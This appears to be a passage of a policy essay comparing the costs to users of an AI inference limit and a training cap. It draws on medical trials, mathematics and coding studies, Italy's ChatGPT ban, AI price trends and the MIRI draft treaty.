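A limit affects the quality of answers because current models can use extra computation to improve them. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each step takes tokens. Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?* describes a test of 14 open models in which reasoning models used an average of 543.5 tokens per question and standard models used 37.7. Anthropic writes in its post on the coding agent, "In general, the longer the model thinks, the better the output."

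A provider with a fixed supply therefore has to choose between more answers and better ones. Ord (2025) calculates in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can serve only 1% as many tasks. The cluster in the example would fall from 8.6 billion answers a day to 86 million, even before any cut.

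When a provider cuts computation, quality usually falls by less. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared models' benchmark scores with the number of tokens they used. Extra tokens raised scores by less and less, and beyond some point did not help. In most periods, the run with the most tokens did not get the highest score. A provider that trimmed reasoning from runs past that point would save computation without making users' answers worse.

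However, the effect differs between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla also compared two models that OpenAI released on the same day. On a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger one gained about five times as much per additional token, while on another benchmark the smaller one gained more. A uniform 30% reduction would therefore do little harm to some requests and a lot to others, and people with hard problems would probably lose most. Shortening every answer slightly makes sense for easy questions. For long tasks that fail if they run out of tokens, it may be better to complete 70% of them and refuse the rest.

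Developers under a training cap would have reason to use more inference in place of training, and Ruiloba Portilla's data suggest how much more. On a test of graduate-level science questions, models needed about 14 times as many inference tokens to match the score of models trained with ten times the computation (1.6 million compared with about 111,000). However, smaller models usually need less computation per token.

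Quality can also differ between users. When developers improve a model by training it with more computation, everyone who uses the model gets the improvement. Ord points out that extra inference can go to one task or one customer. A provider might use 1,000 times as much inference on a hard mathematics problem as on a simple question. Customers with more money can also buy more inference. OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for access to the version of its models that used the most. Ostrovsky notes that free chatbots use only limited computation for reasoning.

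Ord is describing a market without a legal limit, so the inequality would exist anyway. A binding limit could widen it if providers rationed by price. A customer who bought 100 times the usual reasoning for one answer would use as much of the fixed supply as 100 ordinary answers, and the higher price per token would push other users towards shorter reasoning or cheaper models. Equal quotas would narrow the gap, because even a rich customer could not buy that much reasoning for every question. They would also prevent a researcher from using that much on the one problem that justified it.

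### Efficiency and growing demand

Better software lets people do more under a limit set in FLOP, as V4-Pro's savings on long documents showed. In the example, a 30% reduction in the FLOP per token would make up for the whole cut. Models that can reach the same answer in fewer tokens also help. A regulator could cancel either gain by lowering the limit to match, as Aguirre's plan would allow.

Better chips help only in some cases. If the limit applies to a cluster's peak speed, as in the example, a provider gains by keeping its chips busier. Raising utilisation from 20% to 40% would double the tokens. If the limit counts the operations that chips actually perform, keeping them busier doesn't help, because idle time doesn't count towards the limit. A chip that is only faster does not loosen either kind of limit. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* reports that Nvidia's newer B300 produces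 1,779 tokens a second, 1.8 times as many as the H200 at the same speed per user. But the B300 can also perform more than twice as many operations a second, so under a limit on peak speed a provider could install fewer than half as many B300s as H200s. The B300 would help much more under a limit on the number of chips.

Efficiency is improving fast. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one widely used set of benchmarks falls about 73-fold a year. This is the median of widely varying rates, and leaving out one outlying group of results gives a weighted average of 27-fold. Both figures measure cost in money, so they include cheaper chips and lower margins as well as savings in computation. The FLOP needed will therefore have fallen more slowly.

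Ostrovsky finds that larger models, and the customers they attract, have so far more than used up these efficiency gains. For example, The Decoder's *Google CEO says Pichai says people "love" AI Overviews* reports that Google had cut the cost of some AI answers in its search engine by 30%, yet its chief executive said in the same quarter that a shortage of computation was holding back revenue.

According to Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), the company processed 9.7 trillion tokens in May 2024, about 480 trillion in May 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. The cluster in the example could produce about 260 trillion a month. If that had been Google's whole allowance, it would have covered 27 times the company's usage in May 2024, about half in May 2025 and a twelfth in May 2026. Google probably serves many of these tokens with models smaller than the one in the example, so the limit would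 have started to bind somewhat later. To stay within a limit fixed at its May 2025 usage, Google would have had to reduce its FLOP per token by about 85% by May 2026.

Growth has continued since then. Traffic from developers who build on Google's models rose 40% in three months to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Not all of this growth represents more help for users. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* cautions that token counts mostly measure computing effort, and a model that reasons at greater length uses more tokens to answer the same question.

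Under a fixed limit, growing demand can reduce what each existing user gets, even though it does not reduce the total service. In the example, the quota after the 30% cut was 2 million tokens a day. If the number of agent users doubled, the quota would have to fall to 1 million. A new model that needed half the computation per token would then raise it to 4.5 million, still less than the 5 million tokens that each task takes.

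## What would medicine, science and business lose?

The harm from an inference limit depends on what people would have done with the tokens they lose. Some of the best-tested benefits of AI come from medical systems that need very little computation. A single task in software or mathematics can need thousands of times as much, or a million times as much, and its benefit is often harder to value.

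Providers rarely publish how much computation a single use takes, but the price of that use gives a rough guide. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, one dollar rents an H100 for half an hour. If the chip runs at 20% of its peak speed, as in the example cluster, it performs about 4 × 10^17 FLOP in that time. A customer's dollar probably buys less computation than this, because it also covers staff, research and profit.

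### Reading mammograms

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system determined whether each mammogram needed one radiologist or two, and helped them spot cancers.

Breast cancer screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and had the same rate of false alarms, according to the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, *Lancet*, 2026). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI group had 29% more cancers detected and that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

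The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The news site ecancer reported this as a 12% reduction, but the statistical uncertainty ranges from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial therefore showed that AI was not appreciably worse on this measure, but not that it was better. Finding more cancers also does not prove that fewer women will die, since some cancers would never have caused harm.

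The computation can be roughly estimated from the size of the images. ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, needs about 8 × 10^9 FLOP for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. A mammogram with 12 million pixels is about 240 times as large, and an examination normally has four, so one pass through such a network would take about 8 × 10^12 FLOP. A commercial system may combine several networks, but even ten would need less than 10^14 FLOP per examination, which an H100 running at 20% of its peak speed could do in less than half a second. In theory, the example cluster of 100,000 H100s could process every examination in the trial's AI group in under a second.

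### Advising clinicians

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model to check clinicians' work. Penda's clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and see a wide range of illnesses. As an officer fills in a patient's record, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o without identifying the patient. The model returns advice with a green, yellow or red signal, and the officer may ignore the advice.

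Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), from Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. According to OpenAI, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. A later randomised trial could not confirm the improvement in patients' health that fewer errors should bring.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report that trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officer did not. Failure included unresolved symptoms, a missed diagnosis or an unplanned move to emergency care. After adjusting for differences between officers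 and clinics, they estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer to one more, so the difference was not statistically significant.

Expert reviewers did judge officers' notes to be better with the tool. The odds that an officer recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Patients' antibiotics also cost $0.15 less on average.

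Several factors may explain why better notes did not clearly improve patients' health. Treatment failures were rare, Penda's standards were already high, and the trial was only large enough to detect a big effect. Officers also often disregarded good advice, a problem that more inference would not have solved. Reviewers examined 1,000 cases with a red alert and rated about 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of these cases, and the reviewers thought their decision to follow or ignore it was unjustified in 72%.

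The language model cost $0.04 per patient, which would rent an H100 for 72 seconds and pay for about 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP. The tool limits each reply to 1,024 tokens, so the real figure may be several times lower. At this price the tool saves more on antibiotics than it spends on inference, and the price could more than triple before that saving disappeared. (The saving is itself uncertain, and could be as low as four cents.)

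Exempting small models from an inference limit would protect the benefit that MASAI measured. It would not cover AI Consult, which relies on a large general-purpose model, but the evidence that AI Consult helps patients is weaker. Judging by these trials, the exemption would keep most of the proven medical benefit. The unproven benefit could still be large. Doctors and patients use general chatbots for many purposes that nobody has tested in a trial, and a clinic with fewer trained staff than Penda might gain more from AI Consult.

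A regulator could instead exempt any task that uses little computation. A threshold of 10^17 FLOP would exempt both mammogram analysis and AI Consult, but it would also exempt nearly all ordinary chat, because a chatbot's answer of 1,000 tokens takes only about 2 × 10^14 FLOP. To exempt medical uses but not chat, the regulator would need a rule based on the task's purpose.

Hospitals might not need an exemption from inference limits if providers rationed by price. Analyzing a mammogram for half a second on an H100 costs about 0.03 cents, so a hundredfold price increase would add only about three cents. A queue or a ban on new chips could do more harm, because hospitals could not pay to avoid it.

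### Open problems in mathematics

Research can need far more computation per task. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes in unusual detail how much, using problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues these problems, chose 68 that were still open in August 2026 and whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each AI model had one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 of inference or 72 hours, whichever came first. The model had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step.

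OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, for $218 and $247. Four other models solved none with the same budget, so extra inference on an older model may not replace a newer one. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
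| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The benchmark run alone cost roughly $20,000. Yet the cheapest successful attempts at each of the five solved problems cost only $1,586 in total. At least 97% of the money was spent on attempts that failed, including 172 attempts at problems that Astra never solved.

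This makes research hard to ration by value, because a mathematician cannot tell in advance which attempts will fail.

The effect of a limit would also depend on its form. A quota of $300 per attempt would have allowed the solutions to problems 74 and 126 but prevented the other three, since none of those succeeded for less than $363. A limit on total spending would have done less damage. If Epoch AI had dropped 30% of its attempts at random, it would have lost an average of only 0.7 of the five solutions, or 14%, because three of the problems had more than one successful attempt. With so few successes, these figures only illustrate the difference.

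The results do not show how many more problems a given increase in inference will solve, because Epoch AI changed the set-up as well as the budget in its extra attempts and tried some problems more often than others. It describes these attempts as less systematic and does not count them in Astra's score.

The format of the proofs also accounted for some of the inference. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, on distances between points in the plane, the ordinary proof took 18 pages. A later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite. Mathematicians willing to check proofs by hand could therefore get some of the same results with less inference.

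Companies' announcements suggest much lower costs. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find solutions to ten problems would cost roughly $2,000. That is about $200 each, close to what Epoch AI paid for many of its successful attempts. But Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) warn in *FrontierMath Erdős* that companies often announce successes without disclosing the failures or the full cost.

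AI can solve more than those two problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month.

Even the $220,000 would rent only 110,000 chip-hours, or a little over an hour of the example cluster. A country under an aggregate limit could easily set aside that much computation for mathematics, but university mathematicians might still lose access if they had to outbid companies for it.

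### Protein structures

AlphaFold, a specialised model from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from the sequence of its building blocks, typically within minutes on one chip. A ten-minute prediction on an H100 chip would use about 10^17 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the computation used in a $300 attempt at an Erdős problem.

Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have published more than 200 million predicted protein structures in a free database. Looking one up requires no new inference, so biologists could still use the database even under a severe inference limit. The limit would affect only new predictions, such as those for proteins a laboratory has just designed.

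Mathematicians can likewise keep using a published proof without running the model again. In both fields, an inference limit would delay new results but not affect existing ones, whereas a clinic needs new inference for every patient.

### More code than finished software

Software developers were among the first to adopt AI widely, and economists have measured its effects in detail. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did afterwards.

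The increase in developers' output depends heavily on how it is measured. With all the AI tools together, developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits (bundles of saved changes), worked on 50% more projects, and published 30% more releases, the finished versions that others can install.

People still have to review the code, combine it with other people's work and decide what to publish, and AI has sped up these later stages less. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and zero would mean that they cannot replace each other at all. With equal weights, which are chosen here only for illustration, a single stage of production would look like this:

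output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human effort^−3)^(−1/3)

Code and human effort both start at 1. If code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%. If an inference limit then cut code by 30% from 2.8, output would fall by less than 3%, because reviewers had more code than they could use. Deeper cuts would reduce output further, and returning to the original amount of code would erase the whole gain.

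Coding activity greatly overstates the losses from an inference limit. If developers lost AI completely and returned to their old habits, commits would fall by 64% but releases by only 23%. A 30% cut in inference would presumably have a much smaller effect.

Even the number of releases may overstate the benefit to the public. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps had risen overall across four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. This comparison leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which may provide some of the benefit.

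The adopters in the study chose to use AI, so even after matching they may have differed from other developers in ways that raised their output. Demirer and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% less productive. The gains look smaller across programmers as a whole. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) covers 160,000 developers and estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this raises quarterly code output by 3.6%.

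Businesses report a similar gap between activity and results. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) describes a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people at many kinds of organisations. Eighty percent said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax. About 6% credited AI with at least 5% of those earnings and called its effect significant. The 37% is a share of respondents, so it does not measure how much money a limit would cost.

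AI can also bring real benefits that don't show up in earnings. If competing companies all save money with AI, they may have to pass the savings on to customers through lower prices, and none of them will report higher profits. Other companies may still be reorganising their work. Both groups would lose something under a limit, even though their accounts show no gain today. About 20% of respondents said that the cost of running AI already restricted their use, and these organisations would probably be among the first to cut back if prices rose.

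### Computation and benefit

Coding agents need much more computation than the medical systems. The agent task in the earlier example used 5 million tokens, or about 10^18 FLOP, which is at least 10,000 times as much as a mammogram. The example cluster could handle very different numbers of cases:

| Use | Computation per case | Cases per day on the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography examination | Under 10^14 FLOP | Over 17 billion |
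| Clinic visit with AI Consult | Up to 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP | At least 120 million |
| New protein structure | About 10^17 FLOP | About 14 million |
| Coding agent's task | About 10^18 FLOP | About 1.7 million |
| $300 attempt at an Erdős problem | Up to 10^20 FLOP | At least 16,000 |

These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of several, but the differences between uses are much larger. Limiting the use of AI on mammograms would free almost no computation. A government that needed to cut total inference by 30% would have to make nearly all of the cut in uses that are both heavy and common, such as coding agents. It could therefore protect hospitals and most research laboratories with little effect on everyone else, if it could identify them.

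### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

People in Italy suddenly lost access to ChatGPT at the beginning of April 2023, when the country's data protection authority blocked it over privacy concerns. The authority lifted the ban about four weeks later, after OpenAI had responded to those concerns.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) gave the first estimate of how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected software developers. It compared over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries, and found that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered.

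A year later, the same economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which reached a different conclusion. It used data on more than 36,000 users to compare the four working days before the ban with the four after it. Experienced developers' overall output did not change systematically, although they did slightly less routine work, such as fixing simple bugs. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two business days of the ban, and the quality of their work also rose.

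Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down because it often gave wrong answers at that time, and beginners needed longer to find and correct them. They cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect, and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) found a loss in a longer study, *Beyond Code*, which followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it. They estimate that losing ChatGPT reduced Italian developers' productivity by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, developers' knowledge sharing, such as reviewing one another's code, rose by 9.6%. They also found that ChatGPT increased beginners' productivity the most, which contradicts the earlier result.

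The different time spans may explain part of the disagreement. Software projects take weeks, so a four-day study can miss most of the effect, and beginners may at first have been busy replacing the work ChatGPT had done for them. The longer study is a better guide to the ban as a whole. But both papers measure activity on public GitHub projects, and the later research on releases shows that such activity can change much more than the amount of finished software.

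Many developers could also get round the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Italians shared instructions online, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative evidence that more people began to use such tools. Developers could instead switch to GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, or to the chatbots Claude and Bard, which all kept working in Italy. Bonabi and colleagues conclude from their checks that switching and VPNs probably did not affect their estimates much.

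An average over all developers also understates the effect on those who depended on ChatGPT:

average loss = share of developers who lost access × loss for each of them

If only a quarter of Italian developers used ChatGPT and lost access to it, an average loss of 6.4% across all developers would mean a loss of about 26% for each of those users.

A lasting limit on total inference would be harder to get around than Italy's ban on ChatGPT. People in Italy could switch to Claude or use a VPN to reach computation that the ban didn't cover. A worldwide limit would restrict all providers at once. A VPN would change only where a request seemed to come from, and any extra tokens would have to come from someone else's share.

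Users would also have more to lose now. Demirer and colleagues estimate that simple autocomplete tools raised software releases by 10%, while the full set of later tools raised them by 30%. Companies that have reorganised their work around agents might find it hard to go back. If the effect that Bonabi and colleagues found lasted, developers might also learn fewer new skills over several years.

Yet the ban was harsher than a moderate limit in that it cut off ChatGPT completely, while people under a 30% cut could keep the uses that mattered most to them. They would also have time to adjust, for example by switching to smaller models or training more staff. We therefore cannot predict the losses from a lasting limit by scaling the Italian results up or down.

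## What does a training cap cost the same users?

Someone who used ChatGPT the day before a training cap took effect could use it in the same way the day after. Over the following years, though, they would miss out on better models, rely on a model with increasingly outdated knowledge, and probably pay more for each answer than they would have without the cap. A hospital or laboratory might also be unable to train the specialised version it needs.

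### Better models

GPT-6 Astra solved Erdős problems that other models failed to solve on the same budget, which is one example of what a better model adds. Such improvements arrive quickly. By mid-November 2026, two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led Epoch AI's capabilities index. Yet when Epoch AI tried them on real tasks from its own work, neither met its standard for employees. A training cap at that point would have prevented a lot of possible improvement.

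The best models also cost more to use. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the cost of running the top-scoring model of the day on three benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Part of the improvement in scores therefore came from spending more on each answer. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, cost-efficient models improved only about half as fast when running costs were held constant. Holding costs constant made much less difference in mathematics and software engineering.

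A user with a fixed budget may therefore lose less from a training cap than the headline scores suggest, at least on science questions. But top performance soon becomes affordable. On the mathematics benchmark, a model that cost $0.10 to run could match the score a $1.00 model had achieved about three months earlier. A cap would first hurt users who can pay for the best model, and soon afterwards everyone who would have used the cheaper version.

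### Old knowledge and specialised versions

A model learns facts from its training data, so it lacks information about later events unless someone trains it further or supplies that information with the question. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, suggest rating models for particular uses and note that these ratings may expire as the data ages, faster in some fields than in others. For example, a medical guideline can change within a year, while school algebra stays the same.

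Software can search for the new guideline and add it to the model's input. This requires no training, but it takes more inference because the model has to read the extra text on every request. Developers can also update the model. Suppose a year of new medical research amounts to 1.5 million papers of 8,000 tokens each, or 12 billion tokens. Training V4-Pro on them once would take about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a third of the amount at which the MIRI draft starts to require approval. A yearly medical update would be possible even under that strict cap, although the developer would have to check that the new training had not damaged older skills. Updating the model's knowledge of everything else would take much more compute.

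Some models need more than an update. Frazier and Reddie describe a model trained mainly on English-language medical literature from North American hospitals. If clinics in rural sub-Saharan Africa used it to analyse their records, it could make mistakes because the patients, illnesses and notes differ from those in its training data. Fine-tuning helps, but they argue that it cannot fully correct what a model learned in pre-training. A developer might then want to retrain the model from scratch on better data, which a strict cap could forbid.

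The problem is sometimes less serious. Reviewers approved of most of the advice they examined from the American model that Penda uses in Nairobi. But Penda's clinicians write their notes in English, and the model may do worse in languages and regions that its training data barely covers.

### Why the price of use would fall more slowly

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats an example from the same research. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at about 30 cents a question. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna reached roughly the same score for 0.04 cents a question. If governments had stopped all training in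 January 2025, nobody could have made Luna, and users who wanted answers of that quality would have had to keep using o3 or a similar model.

Estimates of how fast AI prices fall vary widely. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, while Gundlach and colleagues found 5-fold to 10-fold. The decline also seems to slow. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, a Turkish newspaper report on Roodman's research, gives a fall of 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter after two years. At the slower rate, the price falls less than fivefold a year. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that benchmark questions do not cover everything people use AI for.

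It is hard to isolate how much of this decline depends on new models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) comes closest, with two price indices for January 2025 to July 2026. The first tracks each model's list price while it stays on sale, and it fell by 7% a year. The second adjusts for the capability of all models on sale, including new ones, and it fell by about 40% a year. Following existing models alone therefore misses 86% of the decline (measured in logarithms). Two months, February and September 2025, account for half of the total change. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the index in those months, while the prices of existing models hardly moved.

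The 86% figure is uncertain, with a plausible range of 37% to 97%. Zhu's adjusted index also did not fall between January and July 2026, and the data are not enough to establish any decline in the price per completed task. The 40% figure is much smaller than Roodman's 13-fold drop partly because Zhu averages list prices across the market, while Roodman uses the lowest price for reaching a given score. A customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model gains far more than average list prices suggest, and would lose more under a training cap.

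Gundlach and colleagues divide the decline by cause instead. On GPQA Diamond, their figures for the most cost-efficient models give:

5.3-fold fall a year ≈ 3.2 (algorithms) × 1.4 (hardware) × 1.2 (competition)

They estimate the effect of algorithms from models with published parameters, which have thin profit margins because any company can serve them, and then remove the effect of cheaper hardware. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 70% of the fall on this benchmark and about half on the mathematics benchmark, where competition had a larger effect. But "algorithms" includes everything that reduces the computation needed for a task. Many of these improvements arrive in new models, while some could come from better software for running old ones.

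New models are cheaper to run partly because developers make them smaller and train them on more data. Ruiloba Portilla found that models were shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training computation. A smaller model needs more training to reach the same quality but uses less computation each time someone runs it. A training cap limits how much extra training developers can do to make models smaller.

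The effect depends on how high the cap is. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is above the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24. The smaller gpt-oss-20b took about a ninth as much, so the draft would allow a developer to train such a model with approval. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 would allow both and leave developers a lot more compute to make cheaper models.

With fewer new models to offer, companies might compete by cutting the prices of old ones. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze prices within six weeks. But competition does not always lower prices quickly. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) tracked open-weight models, which several companies sell at once, and found that prices rarely changed over 43 days, though that is too short a period to rule out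 a gradual decline.

Cheaper chips would continue to lower the price of inference under a simple training cap. The MIRI draft would slow that decline more than a simple cap would, because it also restricts research on more efficient AI chips and better inference algorithms. Scher and colleagues want these restrictions because each improvement makes a secret training project easier to run or hide.

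A slower price decline would matter most for uses that need a lot of inference. A $300 attempt at an Erdős problem would cost $23 after a year if prices fell 13-fold, but about $210 if only hardware improved. Penda pays four cents per patient for its language model, so even a free model would save it only that much.

### What the MIRI draft's exceptions would restore

Article IV, paragraph 4 of the draft lets the treaty body make exceptions to the training limits for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the body's director considers safe. An exception could allow a supervised run above 10^24 FLOP, or have inspectors normally approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Article VIII permits and encourages research on specific applications, including diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, provided it does not advance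 general capabilities.

These provisions could prevent most of the loss of specialised models. They also partly address Frazier and Reddie's objection that strict compute thresholds may stifle research in public health, climate modelling and materials science. However, the treaty body "may" grant an exception but would not have to, and the Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, could veto it. A company might never start if it had to raise money before it knew whether it could train its model.

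Many specialised medical models would not need an exception. The image network used earlier to estimate the computation for mammogram analysis needs about 8 × 10^12 FLOP per examination. Training it for ten passes over a million examinations would take about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, a fortieth of the amount that requires approval. The exception matters more for large scientific models, or for a medical language model that a developer trains from scratch on data from African clinics.

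The exception for medical technology would do little for the general-purpose models that doctors also use. Penda's clinicians might benefit from a better successor to GPT-4o, but the same model could also write software and help with AI research. If the treaty body approved it as medical technology, almost any general model could qualify and the cap would lose its purpose. Users would therefore still go without better general models and miss most of the savings from new, more efficient ones. The exception for safety evaluations would restore neither benefit, although it could help researchers find out when lifting the cap would be safe.

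### How the losses change over time

An invented example shows why the comparison between the two limits depends on how long they last. Suppose that people's use of AI is worth 100 units a year. Without any limit, quality grows by 30% a year and adoption by 10%. A training cap freezes quality but lets adoption grow. An inference limit holds use at 70% of its starting level but lets quality improve. After t years, the annual value is:

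with a training cap: 100 × 1.1^t

with an inference limit: 70 × 1.3^t

| Year | No limit | Training cap | Inference limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| 2 | 143 | 110 | 91 |
| 3 | 204 | 121 | 118 |
| 4 | 292 | 133 | 154 |

Users lose more under the inference limit at first, but after about 2.1 years they lose less per year under it than under the training cap. Over the first four years, they get a total of 464 units under the training cap and 433 under the inference limit. Making up for the early losses takes until the fifth year, when the total under the inference limit moves ahead.

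This result is very sensitive to the growth in quality. If that rate changes and everything else stays the same, the annual values cross at a different time:

| Growth in quality per year | Years until the inference limit costs less per year |
|---|---|
| 10% | Never |
| 20% | 4.1 |
| 30% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 1.1 |

At 10%, quality grows only as fast as adoption, so users under the inference limit always get 70% of what they would get under the training cap. We can't tell from benchmark scores which rate is realistic, because a model's value may grow much less than its capabilities. Similarly, developers' output of code grew far more than their releases.

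The starting loss matters too. The example assumes that losing 30% of use means losing 30% of its value. If providers managed to remove only the least valuable uses, the loss would be 9%, as in the earlier straight-line example, and the inference limit would overtake the training cap after about seven months.

The example probably somewhat overstates what users would lose under the training cap, because developers could still improve existing models with limited post-training and better software around them. It may also understate what users would lose under the inference limit, because newer models often use more tokens per task, so a fixed supply of computation could serve fewer and fewer tasks. Neither column includes the risk of catastrophe that the limits are supposed to reduce.

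On these numbers, users would lose less from a one-year training cap than from a one-year inference limit. But Scher and colleagues think their proposed halt might last for decades, and over that time even a modest loss of improvement each year would add up to a large loss.

### Patients now and patients later

Suppose an inference limit takes a diagnostic tool away from a clinic, and a patient dies this year as a result. Suppose also that a training cap keeps developers from building a better tool, and a patient whom that tool would have saved dies in three years. People disagree about whether the first death should count for more.

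One reason to give more weight to a patient who loses an existing AI tool than to one whom an untrained model would have helped is that doctors can identify the first patient. Health economists use the term "rule of rescue" for people's willingness to spend more on saving a known person in danger than on saving the same number of unknown people. Some would also argue that taking away help people rely on is worse than failing to create new help. The benefit of an existing tool is also easier to establish, since researchers can test it in a trial, while nobody knows what an untrained model would have done.

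The opposing view is that a patient who will fall ill in three years is probably alive today and has just as much to lose. Vaccination and road safety programmes also save people nobody can name, and few would say those lives matter less. On this view, uncertainty about the benefit is a good reason to give the future patient less weight, but a later date isn't. If the better tool had a 50% chance of arriving and working, losing that chance would count as half an expected death.

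Advocates of faster development extend this reasoning to every year of delay. If new AI models would help cure diseases, they argue, a halt harms the people who die of those diseases in the meantime, even though no one can identify them. Advocates of a halt reply that better medicine would not help people killed in a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities" but argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they want leaders to weigh the risks and benefits of pauses of different lengths.

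A rough calculation shows how much a halt would have to reduce the risk of extinction to save more lives than it loses, counting only people now alive. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If new models would immediately halve that number, which is a very optimistic assumption, a five-year halt would lead to 150 million extra deaths, or 1.9% of the people now alive. The halt would therefore have to reduce the probability of extinction by more than 1.9 percentage points. A thirty-year halt would lead to 900 million extra deaths and would have to reduce the probability by more than 11 points, which is impossible if the risk is only 10%.

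If new models would prevent only 1% of deaths, a thirty-year halt would lead to 18 million deaths, and lowering the risk of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points would be enough to offset them. The required reduction is smaller if one counts years of life, because many of the people who die each year are old, while extinction would kill people of every age. It is much smaller still if one counts people who have not yet been born.

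## Why limit inference at all?

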